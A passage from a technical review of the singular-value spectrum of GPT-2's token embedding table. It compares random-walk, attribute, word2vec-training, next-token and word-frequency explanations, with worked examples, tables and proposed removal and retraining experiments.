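Some other coordinates have unusually large averages and vary unusually little between tokens. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector to mark where the token is in the text. These position vectors are close to zero in most coordinates, and the unusual coordinates are mostly the ones where they are not. Training may have kept token vectors from varying much there so that they interfere less with position. That would give the bulk unequal variances for a reason unrelated to word meaning, but it would not explain the large averages.

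The notes also describe a tight clump of tokens with low values on coordinate 138 and nearly identical, short vectors. Many come from web code or damaged text. The researcher suspected that they were common in the text used to build the tokeniser but rare in the text used to train the model. If so, vector length is an unreliable guide to how often a token appeared in training, since these rare tokens have short vectors like common ones.

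These notes are exploratory. They cover one model and rely mostly on scatterplots, and the author acknowledged that they should include more numbers on the correlations. The leading-space result is the most convincing, because the two clusters are visible and anyone can check which tokens begin with a space. The proposed purpose of coordinate 138 is a guess.

Studies of other models support the link to frequency. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) reports that the first singular direction of LLaMA-2's output table closely tracks token frequency. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) connects unusually large coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens appeared in training. Those coordinates belong to the models' internal vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about an embedding table.

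### Information in low-variance directions

Raunak and colleagues tested whether the directions with more variance are more useful in GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. They built sentence vectors from only the top, middle or bottom 100 of the 300 principal directions and trained a simple classifier on each set. These are the GloVe accuracies, in per cent, on three of their nine tasks.

| Directions used | Share of variance | Film reviews (MR) | Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | Sentiment (SST2) |
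|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 100% | 75.7 | 91.8 | 78.0 |
| Top 100 | 53% | 70.7 | 90.1 | 72.5 |
| Middle 100 | 37% | 73.0 | 87.8 | 75.3 |
| Bottom 100 | 10% | 67.6 | 83.7 | 69.5 |
| Random vectors | n/a | 61.7 | 78.9 | 60.6 |

The bottom 100 directions beat random vectors on seven of the nine tasks, so they contain information about words. Directions with more variance still did better, with the top group beating the bottom group in 25 of 27 comparisons across all three kinds of vectors.

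Accuracy stopped improving after about 200 directions, so the bottom 100 are informative but largely redundant once the others are available. This kind of redundancy is common. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six models that turn passages of text into vectors and found that the vectors worked nearly as well on 26 tasks with half their coordinates removed. Directions can therefore carry information even if removing them does little damage.

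Syntax was even less closely tied to variance. Raunak and colleagues reduced each GloVe vector to its position along a single direction and tried to predict two features of a sentence's grammatical structure. Average accuracy was 18.4% on one task, where guessing gives 12.5%, and 6.7% on the other, where guessing gives 5%. Accuracy did not rise or fall with the direction's variance, and the best direction for each task was among the bottom 100. The lack of a trend is better evidence than the two top-ranked directions, because most directions differed by less than a percentage point and one of the 300 had to rank first. With fastText, the bottom 100 directions together scored 56.8% on one of these tasks and the top 100 scored 50.7%, although the top 100 have eight times the variance.

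They also removed the mean and the top five directions, a method that had improved word-similarity results for Mu and Viswanath and later for Biś and colleagues. The original vectors did better in 14 of 27 classification comparisons, the altered ones did better in 11, and two were ties. Most of the differences were under one point, so removing these components was closer to neutral than harmful for classification.

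The translation results were more consistent. Raunak and colleagues gave fastText vectors to small translation models and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Removing the mean and four dominant directions lowered the score from 15.91 to 13.24 for Galician, from 6.09 to 4.75 for Belarusian and from 3.24 to 2.92 for Azerbaijani, and removing each extra direction lowered it further. They attribute the losses to missing syntactic information. But they did not try removing four random directions, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss is specific to removing dominant directions.

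### Small singular values inside language models

Staats and colleagues found that trained weight matrices depart from random-matrix predictions at the bottom of the spectrum as well as the top. They studied the attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and the feed-forward matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, but not the embedding tables. One of their removal experiments on BERT explicitly excludes the embedding weights.

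Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle groups. The directions belonging to these smallest values also lined up more closely with individual principal directions of the layer's inputs than the directions in the bulk did, though not necessarily with the principal directions that had the most variance.

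Their explanation of the small singular values depends on the matrix's shape. A random square matrix already has singular values near zero, so a small one is unremarkable. In a random rectangular matrix, all the singular values start well above zero, and training can reduce the weight of a direction by shrinking its singular value. GPT-2's embedding matrix has far more rows than columns, and pure noise of that shape would have a smallest singular value about 78% as large as its largest. A singular value near zero would therefore be as clear a departure from noise as a large outlier.

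GPT-2's table seems to have about a dozen singular values near zero. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues computed the spectrum of GPT-2 small's output table in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), after merging the final normalisation factors into the table. The singular values dropped sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) found a similar drop in the model's final internal states, which effectively used only 757 directions at ordinary numerical precision. Merging the factors changes the table's spectrum, so an analyst should check whether the drop also appears in the original table. If it does, the equation E = S + N with equal-variance noise fails for the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

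These nearly empty directions still help control the model's confidence. Some units in GPT-2's last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely into them. Because the tokens barely differ along these directions, this hardly affects any token's score directly, but it makes the internal state longer. The final normalisation then divides the state by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores and makes the model less confident. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity, first letting the normalisation respond and then holding it constant. Holding it constant made the effect on the model's loss substantially smaller for entropy neurons, but made little difference for randomly chosen neurons.

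Attention heads often have nothing relevant to attend to and attend to the first token instead. Cancedda found that in LLaMA-2 the smallest 5% of directions also carry most of the signal that makes this possible. With those directions intact, removing the next 25% of directions from the internal state after one layer raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

Neither result shows that the token vectors themselves hold information in these directions. Xu (2026) tested this more directly in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, using the centred output tables of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, again with the normalisation factors merged in. Xu replaced the component of each model's final state along the smallest 5% of directions with its average over many documents, holding the normalisation constant. As a control,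 Xu made changes of the same length along random directions.

The changes along the smallest directions moved the scores less overall but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. They raised the loss by 0.17 to 1.23 nats, depending on the model. A rise of 0.69 nats is equivalent to halving the probability of the correct token. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

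This can happen because every token counts equally toward a singular value, while a prediction usually depends on only a few tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", the plausible tokens include *cup* and *glass*. A direction that separates only those two has a tiny singular value in a table of 50,000 tokens, but a small move along it can change which of them is predicted. Xu found that the difference between the two most probable tokens' vectors lay in the directions with the smallest singular values several times more than expected by chance.

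The typical document showed almost no extra loss, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the total increase. Xu also cites work in which removing the smallest 5% to 15% of singular values left accuracy on standard tasks largely unchanged, so a test that scores only right and wrong answers could miss the extra loss. GPT-2 was not among the ten models, and its tied embedding table may behave differently.

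### Three meanings of noise

"The bulk is noise" can mean that it is spectrally random, unstable between training runs, or useless to the model.

The bulk is **spectrally random** if its singular values match those of a table of independent random draws. The Marchenko-Pastur comparison and the shuffling controls test this using only the shape of the table, without running the model.

**Unstable between training runs** means that training again from a different random start would give the tokens unrelated positions along these directions. An analyst can test this with two models that share a vocabulary. The columns of their tables need not correspond, so the analyst uses linear regression to predict the tokens' positions along one direction in the first table from all 768 columns of the second. If the tables were unrelated, the regression would explain about 1.5% of the variance (768/50,257)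 by chance. A much higher figure would mean that both runs had learned the pattern. There seem to be no published results of this test for GPT-2's table. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports entropy neurons in a retrained version of GPT-2 small, which suggests that the nearly empty directions may recur.

**Useless to the model** means that removing the variation would not make its predictions worse.

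An embedding table can meet any one of these descriptions without meeting the others. If training gave each token an arbitrary code so that later layers could distinguish similar tokens, the codes could look random and differ completely between runs, yet the model would fail without them. A cluster of rarely trained tokens could produce a clear outlier that recurs in every run but has almost no effect on how the model processes ordinary text.

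Seddik's comparison on GPT-2 gives only weak evidence about spectral randomness and none about usefulness. The findings on low-variance directions do address usefulness, but they come from other word vectors and models.

### A removal experiment for GPT-2

Testing usefulness on GPT-2 means changing the table and running the model. The experiment needs only the published weights and a modest amount of computing:

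1. Centre the table and sort its directions into groups: the top 8, the next 22, several groups of 38 (5% of the directions) from the bulk, and the dozen or so nearly empty ones.
2. For each group, subtract every token's centred component along those directions, leaving the mean vector in place.
3. Make the change in the input table alone, in the output table alone, and in both. Because GPT-2's table is tied, this requires two separate copies.
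4. Run the original and altered models on about 1,000 documents of ordinary web text. Record the change in loss and the change in the predicted probabilities for each document.
5. Repeat with at least 19 random sets of directions for each group, so that the chance of an ineffective group beating them all is no more than 1 in 20.

The random sets should remove the same amount of variance as the group under test. A random direction removes a variance of about 0.015 on average, so matching GPT-2's strongest direction takes about 13 random directions. Matching a group from the bottom of the spectrum takes fewer random directions than the group contains. The analyst should also report how much the scores changed, because the model's final state may be unusually large along some of the directions.

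Random directions are a poor baseline for judging the bulk as a whole, because they lie almost entirely in the bulk. The right comparison is with the unaltered model. If the bulk is useless, removing any part of it should leave the loss unchanged, including in the tenth of documents where Xu found most of the damage.

A variant randomly shuffles the bulk components among tokens instead of removing them. This leaves the bulk's singular values unchanged and barely changes the full spectrum, because it introduces only chance correlations with the dominant directions. If the loss rises sharply, the bulk contains information about particular tokens that no test based on the spectrum could have detected.

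Performance may drop immediately after a change because the later layers learned to work with the original table, so the drop does not prove that the model needed the information. Training the model briefly with the altered table held fixed, and training the unaltered model for equally long as a comparison, would show how much of the lost performance the altered model can recover. A small drop would also be ambiguous, because the group may contain no useful information or may duplicate information in the rest. Removing several groups together, as well as one at a time, would help to distinguish these cases.

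## Comparing explanations of the spectrum

The original random-walk model rules out dominant directions. Its extensions either assume them or derive them from topic variances that the analyst must supply. Three other accounts start from the attributes that words share, the mathematics of next-token training, and the unequal frequencies of words. Each can produce a few large singular values, so the shape of the spectrum alone cannot distinguish them. They are easier to tell apart by their predictions about the mean vector, the bulk, and which words a dominant direction separates.

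### Words as bundles of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, by Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, replaces the drifting topic with a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal. The basic model assumes that all 2^m combinations of m attributes exist as words. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the balanced version, where half the words in a text have any given attribute, an attribute of strength s multiplies the co-occurrence rate expected by chance by 1 + s if two words agree on it and by 1 − s if they disagree.

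The smallest useful case has four words, *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, and two attributes. Suppose royalty has strength 0.6 and gender 0.3. *King* and *queen* match in royalty but differ in gender, so they co-occur at 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times the chance rate. *King* and *woman* differ in both, so their ratio is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. We can write these ratios, or their logarithms, in a 4 × 4 matrix and compute its eigenvalues.

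| Pattern across the four words | Eigenvalue, ratio to chance | Eigenvalue, PMI |
|---|---|---|
| All four words equal | 4 | −1.08 |
| Royal against not royal | 2.4 | 2.77 |
| Male against female | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| *Man* and *queen* against *woman* and *king* | 0.72 | 0 |

Taking logarithms turns the product of attribute effects into a sum, which removes the last pattern. With m balanced attributes, the only nonzero eigenvalues of the PMI matrix are one per attribute, equal to V × ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)), and one for the constant pattern.

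Word vectors built from the two positive eigenvalues have a royalty coordinate of ±0.83 and a gender coordinate of ±0.56, so *king* − *man* + *woman* exactly equals *queen*. Korchinski and colleagues list the constant pattern's eigenvalue as the largest, but under their formula it is negative when the attributes are balanced. A single table of real vectors cannot reproduce a negative eigenvalue, so these vectors omit the constant pattern and their mean is zero.

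Unbalanced attributes produce a nonzero mean. If one in ten words of running text has an attribute of strength 0.5, the model's formulas place words with the attribute at about 0.64 and words without it at about −0.09. Half the rows in the table have the attribute, so the unweighted mean across rows is 0.28. The frequency-weighted mean is only −0.02.

This near-cancellation is general because, for any word, the ratio of observed co-occurrence to that expected by chance averages exactly 1 over all other words, weighted by their frequency. When associations are weak, PMI is close to that ratio minus 1, so its weighted average is close to zero, and so is the weighted mean vector. Explanations based on co-occurrence therefore predict a small frequency-weighted mean, although the unweighted mean can be large.

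Korchinski and colleagues argue that the spectrum is evidence against the random-walk model. In Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, the PMI eigenvalues are spread widely rather than nearly identical. Attributes of unequal strength would produce such a spread. However, the strengths are inputs to the attribute model, and some choice of them will reproduce any list of positive eigenvalues, so that model doesn't predict how many directions should dominate.

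### Noise and missing words

Real counts are noisy, and real vocabularies do not contain every combination of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues tested both problems in simulations.

The first test added independent noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the PMI matrix. The noise eigenvalues reach about 2σ√V, where V is the number of words, while the attribute eigenvalues grow in proportion to V. With 256 words and σ = 1, the noise eigenvalues reach about 32. An attribute of strength 0.5 has an eigenvalue of 141, well above the noise, but one of strength 0.05 has an eigenvalue of 13 and can't be distinguished from it. Analogies still worked well at about this noise level, but failed when the embedding had so many columns that most held noise.

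This version of the model predicts a nearly flat bulk. If a table has 50,257 rows and 768 columns but there are only a few dozen attributes, the remaining columns correspond to the largest noise eigenvalues, which lie very close together. The smallest singular value in the bulk would be about 96% of the largest, compared with 78% for a table of random numbers. The bulk is much less flat in the GloVe vectors that Raunak and colleagues measured, but the noise in real PMI values is not uniform either.

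The test with missing words used 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added a little noise. Dropping the other words removed over 97% of the matrix entries, but analogy performance remained excellent for embeddings with 12 or more columns. The attributes stay almost uncorrelated in a random subset of about 600 words, so the eigenvalues mostly shrink in proportion to vocabulary size.

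Real vocabularies leave out some combinations of attributes more than others, so attributes can be correlated. For example, nearly all words for royalty are nouns. If two equally strong attributes have a correlation of 0.8 across the vocabulary, the variances along the two principal directions have a ratio of 1.8 to 0.2 instead of 1 to 1. Gaps in the vocabulary could therefore create a dominant direction that no single attribute explains.

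A third test set the PMI of every pair that exemplifies a relation, such as *king* and *queen*, to zero. In a 256-word model, this changed only 0.4% of the entries. Analogies still held in both that model and the Wikipedia data, which suggests that a relation's direction depends on how its words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary.

Other kinds of structure give different spectra. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) models co-occurrence as a function of the distance between words in the tree formed by WordNet, a database that links each word to broader categories. In this model, extra columns add progressively finer distinctions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) considers words such as the months, whose co-occurrence depends mainly on their distance in the calendar. The eigenvectors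 of a matrix with that symmetry are waves around the year, and most come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, so a single direction from a pair has no meaning on its own.

### The order in which training finds directions

A matrix of co-occurrence statistics does not by itself determine the word vectors, because training has to compress it into d columns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out how this happens for a simplified word2vec. They use one table W for words and contexts, approximate the training objective near zero, and weight the pairs so that all of them count equally. Training then amounts to minimising the squared difference between WWᵀ and a target matrix with entries

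M\* = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1),

where R is the ratio of a pair's co-occurrence to chance. For weak associations M\* is close to PMI, but it always stays between −2 and 2. A pair that never co-occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity. For the four royal and common words above, the eigenvalues of M\* are −0.94, 2.57, 1.08 and 0.09, close to those of PMI.

The best word table with d columns consists of the top d eigenvectors of M\*, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, provided these eigenvalues are positive. Its singular values are therefore the square roots of those eigenvalues.

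From a small random start, training learns these directions one after another. If the squared singular value along a direction starts at s₀², it is about halfway to its final value λ at time

τ = (1/λ) log(λ/s₀²).

With s₀² = 0.01, directions with eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1 take 0.09, 0.69 and 4.6 units of time to learn. If training stopped at time 2, the first two would be complete and the third would be at 7% of its final value. Stopping early can therefore exaggerate the drop between the leading directions and the rest, and the directions not yet learned really would be noise left over from the random start. Early stopping probably explains little of GPT-2's bulk, because the bulk has nearly 40 times the variance of the default starting values.

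Karkada and colleagues tested the simplification on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional embeddings. Standard word2vec solved 68.0% of a set of analogies, the simplified version 65.1%, and direct factorisation of M\* 66.3%. Direct factorisation of PMI solved 8.4%, or 50.6% with negative values set to zero. So word2vec's vectors are not the closest rank-d approximation to PMI, because that approximation mostly fits pairs that rarely co-occur.

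The top three directions corresponded to people's names, government and geography, both in word2vec and in the simplified version. By the hundredth direction, the nearest words had no obvious theme. Mu and Viswanath instead found word frequency in the top two directions of their vectors. The difference may come from the smaller vocabulary, which leaves out rare words, or from the weights on pairs. When these weights are unequal, the table's singular values are no longer simply the square roots of the eigenvalues of M\*, and for most choices of weights nobody has a formula for them.

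The study also found a low-rank-plus-noise spectrum in the matrix of differences between the vectors for about 30 pairs of verb forms, such as *went* and *going*. The spectrum looked like a Marchenko-Pastur band with one outlier, which corresponds to the average difference. The low-rank-plus-noise description can fit a family of analogies well whether or not it fits the whole embedding matrix.

### Next-token training

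GPT-2 learns to predict the next token from everything before it, so counts of nearby words may be the wrong statistics. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) starts from a matrix with one row per word and one column per context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred matrix S̃. If its singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, the theory predicts that the word table is UΣ^(1/2), up to a rotation and an overall scale.

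Suppose *dog* and *trout* can follow "The organism that moves is", and *apple* and *tulip* can follow "The organism that grows roots is". Only *dog* can follow a third context, about fur, and only *trout* can follow a fourth, about fins. S̃ then has singular values of 1.58 and 1. The stronger direction separates animals from plants, and the weaker one separates *dog* from *trout*. *Apple* and *tulip* follow only the context about roots, so their vectors are identical. The singular values of the word table are the square roots of those of S̃, 1.26 and 1.

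Every column of S̃ sums to zero, so the mean word vector is also zero. GPT-2's large mean vector must therefore come from something outside this theory, most likely the Adam optimiser.

The theory also shows how word frequency can shape the spectrum. Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyze a case where every context has exactly one possible next word. Half the words follow R contexts each, and the other half follow one context each. With R = 16, the word table has many singular values of 2, many of 1, and a single value of 1.71, whose direction separates common words from rare ones. If all words were equally common, all the singular values would be equal.

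If every context in a corpus were unique, as long contexts nearly always are, the singular values of the uncentred matrix would be the square roots of the word counts, and those of the word table would be roughly their fourth roots. If the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, the first singular value would be about 5.3 times the 768th. This curve would drop quickly and then flatten, somewhat like GPT-2's, but it would have no gap. Each leading direction would also correspond almost entirely to one common word, whereas two of GPT-2's strongest directions separate large groups of tokens with and without a leading space.

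Several assumptions limit how directly the theory applies to GPT-2. The theory treats each context's vector as freely adjustable, but GPT-2 has to compute it from the text. It also describes the limit of very long training, and the evidence that S̃ determines that limit is empirical except in symmetric cases. Most importantly, it requires the embedding table to have at least as many columns as the rank of S̃. Having d ≥ V guarantees this, but GPT-2 has 768 columns for 50,257 tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that a table with fewer columns than the rank keeps the d strongest directions, and a small synthetic experiment with a squared-error objective supports this.

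As expected, a two-layer transformer learned broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants by epoch 20 and learning finer distinctions between epochs 40 and 200. In simplified collections of stories and Wikipedia text, individual directions usually had no clear meaning, but combining the signs of a word's coordinates along the top five to seven directions identified groups such as past-tense verbs and months.

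The same method found meaningful groups in GPT-2. Building S̃ for GPT-2's training text would have required too much computation, so the experiment used the singular vectors of GPT-2's own output table instead. The experiment shows that the leading directions contain information about meaning and grammar, but it does not test whether those directions come from S̃.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* reports that another kind of matrix, a table of a model's scores for many prompts and responses, has low approximate rank. Like a PMI matrix, such a table can have low rank even if the word vectors behind it are isotropic.

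### Word frequency and the white-noise step

Huang and colleagues derive a power-law spectrum from word frequency alone. By Zipf's law, the kth most common word makes up a share of the text roughly proportional to k^(−α). They give every word a vector of length 1, assume that different words' vectors are nearly orthogonal, and weight each word by its share of the text. If the vectors are exactly orthogonal, the eigenvalues of the weighted covariance matrix equal these shares. For example, three words that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a text give eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

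Counting each word once would make all three eigenvalues equal. This account therefore explains the spectrum of tokens in running text, but not dominant directions in the embedding matrix itself.

Even for running text, the derivation gives only a weak guarantee at GPT-2's size. Under the proof, each eigenvalue can differ from the word's share of the text by an amount of order 1/√d, which is about 0.036, or 3.6%, for 768 columns. In Yokoi and colleagues' counts, *the* makes up 5.89% of the text, but nearly every other word has a share smaller than this possible error.

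The next step is to treat all eigenvalues after the first r as white noise with the same variance ν² in every direction, where ν² is the average of those eigenvalues. For α above 1, their sum stays finite as d grows, so ν² shrinks towards zero. Huang and colleagues prove that the Stieltjes transforms of the power-law tail and the white noise become equal as d goes to infinity. Up to sign, the Stieltjes transform is the function g(z) in the Silverstein law.

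The two spectra converge to the same limit, but only because both collapse to zero. Any set of non-negative eigenvalues whose average vanishes would have the same limit, whatever its shape. To learn whether the tail is flat, we have to divide the eigenvalues by ν² first. The paper's next lemma does this, but its proof uses the earlier limit at the point ν²z. That limit holds for a fixed z, so it does not apply at ν²z, which moves towards zero as d grows.

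Calculating the rescaled tail directly gives the opposite result. The table uses α = 1.5 and r = 20.

| Columns d | Median of tail / average | Smallest of tail / average |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| White noise | 1 | 1 |

Both ratios fall towards zero because a few eigenvalues just after the cut hold a growing share of the total. If the bulk were flat, both ratios would go to 1. The power law therefore has neither a gap nor a flat bulk at any size.

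The paper's experiments do not close this gap, because they show spectra from the feed-forward blocks of a GPT-2-sized model, not from its token embedding table. Frequency may still matter a great deal for GPT-2, but it would have to act through training, as it does in the drift of the mean vector.

### What each account predicts

The last column compares the ordinary spectrum, which counts each token once, with one that weights tokens by frequency.

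| Account | Ordinary mean vector | Dominant directions | Bulk | Effect of frequency weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, isotropic prior | Almost zero | None | Narrow band of pure noise | Very common words create outliers |
| Attributes | Zero if balanced, otherwise can be large | One per strong attribute, fewer if attributes overlap | Very flat if the noise is uniform | Mean shrinks; rare attributes lose variance |
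| Word2vec-like training | Depends on co-occurrence | Large eigenvalues of M\* that training has reached | Smaller eigenvalues of M\*, or starting noise | Weights used in training change the directions themselves |
| Next-token training | Exactly zero | Large singular values of S̃ | Weaker distinctions between contexts | Mean is generally no longer zero |
| Word frequency | Almost zero | None | Nearly equal values | Produces the power law |
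| GPT-2 small, measured | About half a typical vector's length | About 10 to 30 by eye | Flattens after a steep start | Unknown |

No row matches GPT-2 in every column. The optimiser could explain the mean, and the attribute, word2vec-like and next-token accounts would then be candidates for explaining the dominant directions. These three may be partly compatible, since words that share an attribute tend to follow the same contexts.

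### How far the results carry over to GPT-2

The theory of word2vec-like training depends on a symmetric matrix, in which the entry for *cherry* and *pie* is the same in either order. Next-token prediction is not symmetric, because *York* follows *New* far more often than it precedes it. GPT-2 also uses the same embedding table for input and output, with twelve layers in between. Its tokens include word fragments and leading spaces, which the Wikipedia experiments did not have. The formula for the order of learning assumes plain gradient descent, while Adam rescales the updates and could cause weak directions to be learned earlier.

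Strong statistical patterns probably still produce strong directions despite these differences. The work on months and other symmetric groups of words compares co-occurrence patterns with both word vectors and language models' internal representations. The internal representations depend on context, so they are only indirect evidence about the token table. The numerical predictions, such as singular values equal to the square roots of the eigenvalues of M\*, lack even this indirect support for GPT-2.

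### Measurements that would separate the accounts

The easiest test needs only GPT-2's published embedding table. Under the attribute model, tokens should form two groups along a direction that reflects a single attribute, whereas under a Gaussian version of the random walk their distribution should have one peak. The two clusters for leading spaces favour the attribute model, at least for those directions. Histograms for the next 20 or so directions would show whether this is typical or whether spelling is a special case.

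The mean vector could distinguish the co-occurrence explanation from the next-token explanation, but only in an embedding table that Adam has not shifted. An analyst could compute the ordinary and frequency-weighted means of the embeddings in one of the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with Coupled Adam. Next-token theory predicts that the ordinary mean is smaller, while weak co-occurrence predicts the reverse.

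A more direct comparison would build both M\* and S̃ from OpenWebText, using the 5,000 most common tokens. It would then measure how much of each dominant direction in GPT-2's centred table lies in the span of the top 20 eigenvectors of M\*, and how much lies in the span of the top 20 left singular vectors of S̃. Unrelated directions would overlap by 20/5,000, or 0.4%. Token frequency alone could produce some overlap, so the comparison should be repeated within groups of similarly frequent tokens.

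Retraining would give the strongest evidence because it changes the possible causes directly. One could train three copies of a small GPT-2-style model on the same text, with the tokens in their original order, shuffled within each passage, or shuffled across the whole corpus. Shuffling within passages keeps the topics but destroys the grammar, while shuffling across the corpus preserves only the token frequencies. A dominant direction that remains after the full shuffle must come from frequency or the training procedure. One that disappears only under the full shuffle points to topics or shared attributes, and one that appears only with the original text depends on word order, which the random-walk model ignores.
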